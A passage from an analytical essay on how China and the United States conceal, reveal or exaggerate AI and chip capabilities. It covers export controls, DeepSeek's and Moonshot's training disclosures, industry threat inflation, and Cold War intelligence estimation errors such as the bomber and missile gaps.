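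If adoption is the main goal, officials can admit they trail at the frontier without much embarrassment, and a rival that watches only the gap between the best models may misjudge how well China thinks it is doing. A country short of chips would also have good reason to say the frontier matters less. Adoption and frontier development overlap, because the data centres that serve millions of users can help train the next model. How a country divides its chips would be better evidence of its priorities than its slogans. If Beijing made ordinary users wait so that one laboratory could run a huge training job, it would be hard to believe adoption came first.

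### Telling modesty from concealment

An admission of weakness is informative only if a strong state would be less likely to make it than a weak one. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that China is behind in AI or is hiding a lead. China might claim to be behind in 90% of its speeches to foreigners in either case, so the outsider would learn nothing from hearing such a claim. An admission in instructions to its own officials could be more informative, because officials who wrongly believe the country is behind may spend money on the wrong problems. If a China that was behind would admit it in such instructions 80% of the time, and a China hiding a lead would do so only 30% of the time, reading one admission would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that China was behind from 50% to 73%.

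*What Does China Want?*, a Pekingnology newsletter post that reproduces part of an article by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, similarly argues that China's claims to want peace deserve weight when Beijing teaches them to schoolchildren and Party members, because doing so makes it harder for leaders to do the opposite later. The post also suggests comparing such messages with government spending. Kang, Wong and Chan analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China's aims are limited. One reader replied that countries seeking dominance rarely announce it, so official language would probably look much the same whether or not China sought dominance.

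Xi's remarks about gaps in AI fall between the two kinds of statement in the example. He was addressing the Politburo, but state media published a summary that he knew foreigners would read. China's spending on chips fits what he said, though a country hiding a lead would want more chips too.

Word counts can also mislead. A count of "Made in China 2025" after mid-2018 would suggest that Beijing had lost interest in the policy, although it was still funding it. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of replies to Kang and his co-authors, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall warn that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses to attack it.

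Outsiders can also see hidden ambition where there is none. In *Translation Matters*, Johnston examines a 2020 State Department report that quoted Xi as wanting a future in which China would "have the dominant position". The Chinese is closer to "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The phrase was mostly used to encourage people, and Johnston found it in 24 documents on the website of the Party's main training school, on subjects that included manufacturing, Covid-19 and lazy young officials.

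Checks like Johnston's depend on access to Chinese texts, and in 2023 the country's largest academic database cut foreign universities off from parts of its collection. Internal speeches would be better evidence, but the full text of Hu's took seven years to appear. AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. In late 2019, OpenAI's best-known language model was GPT-2, which couldn't reliably add two numbers.

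## Hiding chips and computing power from export controls

Export controls give a government a reason to keep quiet about its successes. A country that unveils an advanced chip gains prestige and customers, but it can't be sure whether foreign officials will relax or tighten the controls in response.

Suppose a state has built a very fast computer, and announcing it would bring $30 in prestige and sales. There is a 50% chance that foreign governments respond by tightening export controls and a 10% chance that they relax them, which would be worth $60. Tighter controls would cost $80 to a state that still imports many of its chips and tools, but only $10 to one that foreign suppliers have already cut off.

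| | Still imports a lot | Already cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and sales | +$30 | +$30 |
| Tighter controls (50% chance) | −$40 | −$5 |
| Looser controls (10% chance) | +$6 | +$6 |
| Average value of announcing | −$4 | +$31 |

The importing state does better to say nothing, as long as nobody finds out. If discovery affected the controls as much as an announcement but brought no prestige, it would cost the state $34 on average, so silence would be better than announcing only if the chance of discovery were below about 12%. Silence also gives the state time to stockpile chips. If a stockpile halved the damage from tighter controls, discovery would cost $14, and silence would be better than announcing up to a 29% chance of discovery.

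### Supercomputers missing from the list

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Operators enter voluntarily by running a standard test and submitting their scores. China first ranked first in 2010 and often held that position until 2017, but then its newest machines stopped appearing. insideHPC (2025) dates the halt to 2017, while other accounts put it in 2021 or 2023. These accounts may be describing different machines, because Data Center Dynamics reports that China still had 134 systems on the list in 2023, long after its fastest ones stopped appearing.

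The South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* cited unnamed sources who said Chinese decision makers had withheld new machines from the June 2019 list of the world's fastest supercomputers to avoid worsening trade tensions. The machines could exceed 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), while the leading American system had scored 148.6. Days after the list appeared, Washington still added five Chinese supercomputer developers to its Entity List, which effectively stops listed companies from buying American technology.

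By March 2021 two more Chinese machines had passed an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, on the standard test, The Next Platform reported. No American machine had yet done so. China submitted neither result to the TOP500 ranking, but its scientists published papers about their work on the machines. In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated a quantum computer on almost 42 million processor cores of a new Sunway system, at 1.2 exaflops. The paper was strong evidence that a huge machine existed, but it didn't prove an exaflop by the TOP500's measure, because the simulation used less precise arithmetic than the ranking requires.

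Most specialists think China feared further sanctions. Jack Dongarra, who helped found the TOP500, said Chinese colleagues had told him they weren't permitted to submit results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The Next Platform also collected less flattering explanations. The Chinese machines might have held first place only briefly before a new American system overtook them, and a ranking without China would be much less useful for comparing supercomputers. Fear of sanctions is also a weaker explanation for the silence after April 2021, when Washington blacklisted the laboratories involved anyway.

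In June 2026 China returned to the list with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that scored 2.198 exaflops and took first place from the American El Capitan, at 1.809. The supercomputing centre that houses LineShine risked little by disclosing it, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) had already listed the centre, with a presumption that officials would refuse any export licence. LineShine also uses Chinese-designed processors, so foreign governments have fewer supplies to cut off. This case is close to the right-hand column of the table.

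Even then, the disclosure was selective. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) describes the processors, memory and network in detail but notes that the Chinese side did not say who made the chips or by what process. Naming the factory could make it the next target for sanctions. TOP500 (2026) noted no other big system from China when the November list came out, so the two exascale machines of 2021 remain unranked.

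### A phone on sale and a machine under guard

A company cannot keep a chip secret once it sells phones containing it. Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no information about the processor's power. Buyers ran speed tests and took the phone apart, and within a week TechInsights, a firm that examines electronics, had identified a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The term "7-nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation that was then about two generations behind the most advanced. American export controls aimed to keep China from reaching it.

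Huawei thus got the publicity without making a claim that anyone could quote in a sanctions case. It is unclear whether Huawei chose the date to embarrass Raimondo, but TechCentral reported that Chinese social media users and state media enjoyed the coincidence. SMIC's ability to make 7-nanometre chips wasn't entirely new. TechInsights had found one in a cryptocurrency mining machine in 2022, but that discovery attracted far less attention.

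Raimondo told Congress that she was upset but that the US government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale", according to CNN's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. The distinction was sensible, because one phone shows that a factory can make the chip but not how many it ruins along the way. In October she called the reports "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls, Lim (2023) reported. Washington tightened its rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools that month. It had been preparing new rules before the phone appeared, so the phone probably added pressure but wasn't the main cause.

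China has tried much harder to hide its work on chipmaking machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuits, and the Dutch company ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a guarded complex in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. TechSpot reports that the team finished it in early 2025 and that it could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines.

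The project has reason to stay secret until it succeeds. The machine earns nothing until it can make chips, and revealing it before then invites foreign governments to block the second-hand parts and question the engineers. Those threats matter less once it works. Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Chip Arms Race* (2025) gives 2028 as the official target for working chips and 2030 as a more realistic date. China has announced many times that it wants to be self-sufficient in chips, but it kept its progress secret. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. He may still be right, because producing EUV light is a long way from making chips reliably.

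### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Outsiders often have to rely on what an AI developer says about its computing power. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek stated that training had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and the United States banned its sale to China in October 2023.

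On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. Many news reports treated $5.6 million as the full cost of R1, or even of building DeepSeek, but the V3 report made neither claim. Its figure explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, and it was based on an hourly rental price, which doesn't show what a company spent on buying chips or paying staff.

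The figure for the final training run is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but it uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. Anyone can confirm this, because DeepSeek published the model. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

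Spread over 2.788 million chip hours, the training calculations come to about 330 trillion per second for each chip, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at its standard 16-bit precision. Good engineers routinely reach that rate, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, which is faster. The weak point in this estimate is the token count, which outsiders can't check. Still, much of DeepSeek's saving was real. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million chip hours, mainly because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

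But outsiders can learn almost nothing from the figure about how many chips DeepSeek owned. A company with 50,000 comparable chips could supply 2.788 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days. If DeepSeek had spent ten chip-hours on experiments for every one on the final run, it would have used about 31 million in all and still reported the same $5.6 million. Technical papers normally report costs this narrowly, and the figures mislead mainly when readers mistake them for a company's budget.

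In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't discuss because of export controls. He offered no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought that only around 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H800s and even weaker H20s. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal. SemiAnalysis's estimate therefore implied much less smuggling than Wang's, even though the totals were similar.

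DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 older A100 chips before the controls began. In September 2025, in material accompanying an article in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for early experiments. According to the article, turning V3 into R1 cost an extra $294,000 and used 512 H800s. The cost figure supported the claim that the final training was cheap, while the disclosure about the A100s confirmed that the earlier account had not covered all of DeepSeek's hardware.

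DeepSeek may still have hidden some of its chips. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both could be right if DeepSeek trained V3 on legal chips and used others elsewhere. The official published no proof, and DeepSeek was unlikely to provide any. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money, but that doesn't rule out a hidden stock, because a company with one would still have wanted more chips.

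### What Washington did next

President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. His nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls. Members of Congress asked for restrictions on the H20, and in April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell it to China, which stopped the sales. American officials had discussed such a restriction before R1's release, so the release probably strengthened an existing case for it.

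The tightening lasted about three months. In July the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered the H200 less risky to sell because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Nvidia had also lobbied for the change, but the H200 decision is still the best evidence that visible Chinese success can loosen controls.

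Washington drew different lessons from Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's model. Refusing to sell chips to a rival may seem pointless if it succeeds with similar chips of its own, but if officials think it succeeded with American chips that got past the export ban, they have a reason to enforce the ban better. A state that wants looser controls therefore has an incentive to advertise its domestic hardware and say little about the foreign hardware it still uses.

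The Beijing developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). American technology shares fell. Earlier in the year, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had explained the company's progress by saying that it couldn't simply add more compute, and that this had "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune (2026) reported.

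Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, gave a different explanation. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If he was right about the chips, Zhang's account of scarcity omitted some of the best hardware available. But Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* noted that the evidence was missing. Moonshot denied using American models to train K3, according to Egypt Independent, and China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation charge.

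The White House first responded to K3 by threatening sanctions, Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported, but by the end of July it had not decided whether to restrict Chinese models. Analysts said that K3 showed the limits of chip controls, and it gave the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, a new argument against regulating American developers. The debate had also moved beyond chips. Chow listed three questions facing Washington: how tightly to guard American models, whether to restrict Chinese models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee on China recommended penalties for extracting capabilities from American models and support for an American alternative to cheap Chinese ones.

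The DeepSeek and K3 cases suggest that when a rival's success becomes known, officials first respond with threats and closer enforcement. They may later loosen controls if they conclude that the rival no longer needs American technology. This pattern is based on very few cases, and trade talks and lobbying also influenced them.

### Looking more self-sufficient than one is

A state can gain by encouraging that belief before it is true. In the opening example, suppose foreign officials wrongly think that the importing state built its computer without their technology. If their mistake lowers the chance of tighter controls from 50% to 40% and raises the chance of looser ones from 10% to 25%, the announcement is worth $13 to the state instead of −$4.

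Some experts interpret LineShine this way. Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist in technology policy, told Reuters that China wanted to convince the world that export controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details". LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine has no dedicated AI chips. The TOP500 ranking also leaves out most of the machines that American companies use for AI, and Goodrich thought LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted theirs, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

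Claims about training on Chinese chips, such as Meituan's about its LongCat 2.0 model, are harder to check. A finished model runs on many kinds of hardware and carries no reliable trace of the chips used to train it, so testing LongCat can't confirm which chips Meituan used. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that another developer, DeepSeek, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips at the authorities' urging, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

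A country's chip purchases are better evidence of its capabilities than its announcements. If Chinese chips were good enough, companies would have little reason to pay smugglers for American ones or rent them in Thailand. Turning down chips it could legally buy is closer to a costly signal. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. That would hurt a country desperate for compute, but Beijing might accept the harm to guarantee customers for Huawei, even if it knew that Huawei's chips were worse.

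Beijing may also restrict its own exports. A few days after K3 came out, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3* (Yang, 2026) reported that China was considering tighter controls on AI and semiconductor technology and on foreign purchases of advanced start-ups. Such rules would suggest that China had technology worth protecting. They could also give its developers a legal reason to publish less about how they train their models and on which chips.

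## Companies and agencies with their own reasons to exaggerate

In June 2025, a senior American official accused DeepSeek of having large numbers of banned Nvidia chips, and Nvidia disagreed. Fearon's model does not account for such disagreements because it treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. In AI, companies have most of the information, and several agencies speak for the government, each with a budget to defend.

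Patell and Guest point out that American companies currently seem more motivated and better able to develop powerful AI than their government. The government buys from these companies and relies on them for information. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. An official who repeats a supplier's warning about China may therefore be passing on a sales pitch in good faith. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to the report, he said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

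Foreign governments have to work out which of these speakers to take seriously. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems, on the grounds that military AI would be a race and "speed wins". Yet the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". The simplest explanation is that the two officials disagree, though analysts in Beijing might suspect a trick. Washington would also find it hard to reassure Beijing while its companies and generals were telling Congress something else. But speakers with opposing interests have a reason to expose each other's exaggerations, and careful foreign analysts can learn from that.

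### What each speaker gains

Chip companies want to keep selling to China, which is easiest to argue for when export controls seem to be failing. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the controls had pushed Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers and that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). Lisa Su, chief executive of rival AMD, accepted in September 2025 that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but she also saw a chance to get "an AI stack that is based on American technology out into the world". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) adds that the Trump administration also stood to profit, because it planned to let both companies sell chips in China and take 15% of the revenue.

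Huang's account is partly true. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to the controls with better software and models that need less compute. It also finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, which Huang had no reason to emphasize. China's internet regulator had also reportedly told Chinese companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, so the controls weren't the only thing pushing them towards Huawei.

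Su was disagreeing with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need those chips, so tighter controls would help it. Amodei's argument is strongest if China looks dangerous but still dependent on American chips, while Huang's is strongest if China looks nearly self-sufficient. Both men gain if China looks like a formidable competitor, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seems.

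Other laboratories cite China to win support or avoid rules. Transformer found that OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI argued that, with the right policies, American AI would "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

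Chinese developers tend to stress what they lack. When Moonshot's president said in 2026 that limited compute had "forced us" to work on efficiency, she made the company's results look more impressive and drew attention away from any chips it might have obtained abroad. Such complaints may also help persuade Beijing to support domestic chipmakers.

Agencies can gain money and authority by exaggerating. Hegseth's order also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is an argument for more spending as well as more risk. The Pentagon's request for AI funding had already grown from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI urged it to spend more to counter China. But AI became much more useful in those years, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated.

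### Selling the race

Transformer's May 2026 investigation draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, and others about how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

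Companies also cited competition with China when opposing particular laws. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group funded by Meta ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China while opposing a patchwork of state AI laws.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied the free development of AI to American values, and that several senators then did the same. But senators had their own reasons to worry about China, whose 2017 plan to lead the world in AI had already alarmed Washington.

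Wired reported in May 2026 that the group Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article about the campaign, adds that a marketing agency offered $5,000 per video and supplied sample scripts, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency looked for lifestyle influencers with left-of-centre audiences, who would not learn who had paid for the videos. The money came from Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. The fund had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments.

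The campaign was aimed at Americans, but it also drew a response from Beijing. In June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) called the lobbying group's videos "a grassroots extension" of the official American line and discussed them alongside intelligence assessments, congressional hearings and government tests of Chinese models. The Communist Party's newspaper had a motive for treating the group and the US government as a single source, because readers who put a government test in the same category as a paid video are less likely to believe the test.

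### Who gained from the bomber gap

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Such exaggeration, often called threat inflation, shaped American arguments about Soviet bombers in the 1950s.

An agency can want more weapons than the country needs without being dishonest about its motives. Suppose extra bombers would cost the United States $10 and save it $40 if the Soviet bomber fleet were really large. The country should buy them if it thinks the chance of a large Soviet fleet is above 25%. But taxpayers and the other services bear most of the cost. If the Air Force bears only $2, it will want the bombers whenever the chance is above 5%. If it privately put the chance at 15%, it would have good reason to tell Congress it was 30%. The Army and Navy, which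 compete for the same money, would have reason to give a lower figure.

The armed services had used Soviet threats in budget disputes before. The historian Donald Steury argues in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that Army leaders seized on a general's March 1948 warning of war to justify a larger defence budget. That year, a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought wise.

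At the 1955 Moscow air show, Soviet pilots flew the same ten bombers past six times, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012). Americans counted 60 aircraft and estimated production rates from that number. The U.S. Air Force had primary responsibility for intelligence on Soviet air power, so the service that wanted more bombers also supplied the projections. The CIA and the other agencies at first accepted them.

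Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to become president, opened hearings on American air power in April 1956. His subcommittee was to examine, among other things, whether the Air Force had enough funding. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* reports that it heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 and that "if he is stronger, he may feel that he should attack". The subcommittee concluded that the Soviet Union would gain strategic superiority in the air by 1960 unless the Air Force got more money.

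Senate Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion to the Air Force's budget. *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a news report from June 1956, shows that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the effort "phony", but Republicans still offered a compromise of $500 million. Wilson had an interest too, because he was defending President Eisenhower's budget.

That summer U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found none of the new heavy bombers. The White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. When the CIA began giving Congress lower estimates in November, some members suspected that someone had either inflated the old ones to help the Air Force or cut the new ones to help the White House save money, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The photographs would have settled the question, but nobody could show them to the members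 because the U-2 was secret.

Self-interest doesn't explain all the mistakes. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes a widespread belief that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. Intelligence agencies also underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force in the mid-1950s and Soviet ground forces earlier in the decade. An Air Force and an Army concerned only with their budgets would hardly have made those errors.

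### When an interested speaker is right

In the later dispute over Soviet missiles, Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The low estimates suited the two services that made them, but they were also much closer to the truth. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that officials sidelined the low estimates anyway.

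Some self-interested warnings about Chinese AI have also proved right. American laboratories said that Chinese developers were catching up, and Kimi K3 showed in July 2026 that they were. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic benefits if Washington believes this, and outsiders can't inspect its account records, but they can question the Chinese models. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. That is consistent with distillation from OpenAI, though V3 could also have learned this from ChatGPT text online, and it isn't direct evidence for Anthropic's charge.

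Other warnings go further than the evidence. Chinese models are close behind American ones, but that doesn't mean the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI in China's AI Plus plan and no concerted government effort to centralise compute.

Many people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges, but they can still be wrong. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb reasonably feared that Germany would get one first, yet by June 1942 Germany had decided against a crash programme.

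### Whom to believe

A statement deserves more weight if it hurts the speaker's interests. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese developer has matched the best American models. A laboratory that wants subsidies might say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so its claim should raise the estimate only to 60%. A laboratory that wants investors to think it is far ahead might say so 40% of the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false, so its admission should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

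A statement can hurt one of the speaker's interests and help another. When Huang said that Nvidia had largely conceded China to Huawei, he gave investors bad news, so the loss of sales is easy to believe. He also gave Washington a reason to relax export controls, so his explanation for the loss needs independent support. Transformer's article goes against the publication's own interest in one respect, because it names Transformer's main funder among the organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China.

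Statements that outsiders can check also deserve more weight, whoever makes them. Anyone can test Kimi K3, and Nvidia's sales appear in its published accounts, but few people can check a warning about a secret Chinese project. If five companies that want the same subsidy repeat such a warning, it deserves little more weight than if one had made it, especially if they all heard it from the same source. If the evidence has to stay secret, a government can at least show it to people with security clearances who have an interest in disputing it. For a claim about Huawei's chips, it might ask Nvidia's engineers to examine evidence for tighter controls and Anthropic's to examine evidence against them.

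## How wrong estimates of a rival's technology have been

A state benefits from misrepresenting its strength only if its rival's estimate changes. Governments have often estimated foreign technology from very little evidence, which makes them easier to mislead. They have also made large mistakes when the other side wasn't trying to deceive them.

The table compares seven American estimates with what inspectors and historians later found.

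| Subject | American estimate | What was true | Error | Later explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In 1942, perhaps a year ahead of the US | Germany never had a working reactor | Far too high | Respect for German science, little information |
| First Soviet atomic test | Most probably 1953 | August 1949 | Four years too late | Underrated Soviet industry, uranium supplies and spies |
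| Soviet heavy bombers | 600 to 800 by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 | At least three times too high | Staged fly-past, assumed production rates |
| Soviet ICBMs in 1960 | 500 (Air Force, 1957) | 2 | 250 times too high | Soviet boasts, assumed production rates |
| Soviet ICBMs in 1970 | Fewer than 1,000 (1965) | About 1,300 | More than a fifth too low | Belief that Moscow would settle for second place |
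| Iraq's nuclear work, 1991 | Two sites on the target list | More than twenty | Most of it missed | Concealment, an unexpected method |
| Iraq's nuclear work, 2002 | Restarted, with a bomb likely within the decade | Ended in 1991 | No programme existed | Correction for 1991, Iraq's record of lying |

Predictions of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb varied widely. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies settled on 1953, while Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would "never" build one. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

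Estimates of Germany's atomic programme improved during the war. Late in 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes the success against Germany and the failure against the Soviet Union to how far the United States centralised its atomic intelligence. Groves ran the intelligence effort against Germany himself. Centralisation may well have helped, but Germany was also an easier target, because Allied armies could capture its laboratories and scientists.

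The Air Force made the largest error in the table. The first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, four months after the first American one. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. People in the debate also confused the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number it probably would build.

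### Why the analysts missed

Deception clearly contributed to three of these errors: the bombers, the ICBMs of 1960 and Iraq in 1991. Each time, the deception fitted what American analysts already believed. They thought Soviet factories could build missiles quickly, so Khrushchev's boasts sounded plausible. In 2002 Iraq truthfully denied having a nuclear programme, but hardly anyone in Washington believed it. A false claim probably shifts an estimate most easily when it supports what analysts already believe.

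Many of those beliefs came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as one's own country does. Forecasts that Moscow would raise its missile production to 500 a year were extrapolated from American industry, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). It argues that analysts could have learned about the limits of Soviet production from the bomber mistake if they had been more willing to question their assumptions. Mirror-imaging can also produce underestimates. The United States had given up on calutrons as wasteful, so its analysts didn't look for them in Iraq.

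The habit of assuming the worst pushes estimates of a rival's strength upwards. Suppose the evidence makes any number of missiles from 0 to 200 equally likely, and an analyst expects three times as much blame for each missile underestimated as for each one overestimated. The analyst minimizes the expected blame by reporting 150, because there is then only a one-in-four chance that the true number is higher. An official who takes 150 as the most likely number will think the rival has 50% more missiles than the midpoint of 100. The New York Review of Books accused pessimistic officials in Washington of making this mistake during the Cold War by treating worst cases as probable.

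According to Garthoff's history for the CIA, estimates also went wrong because analysts nearly always treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that Moscow might change them in response to what the United States did. Even a forecast that describes a rival's current plans perfectly can fail if the rival changes them. The large American missile build-up of the early 1960s may have been one reason the Soviet Union built more missiles than analysts expected.

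Analysts also correct for their last mistake. Having missed most of Iraq's programme in 1991, they were reluctant to trust an absence of evidence in 2002. Estimates of Soviet missiles swung similarly, from far too high around 1960 to too low in the mid-1960s and too high again in the 1970s. The 1970s estimates overstated the missiles' quality rather than their number. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy American ones in their silos and the United States would not yet have a comparable weapon. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) finds that the window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

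### Too high or too low?

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, disputed the common view that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet forces. In two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared 51 official forecasts of those forces from the 1960s and early 1970s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the high end of the forecast range reached the actual figure only nine times.

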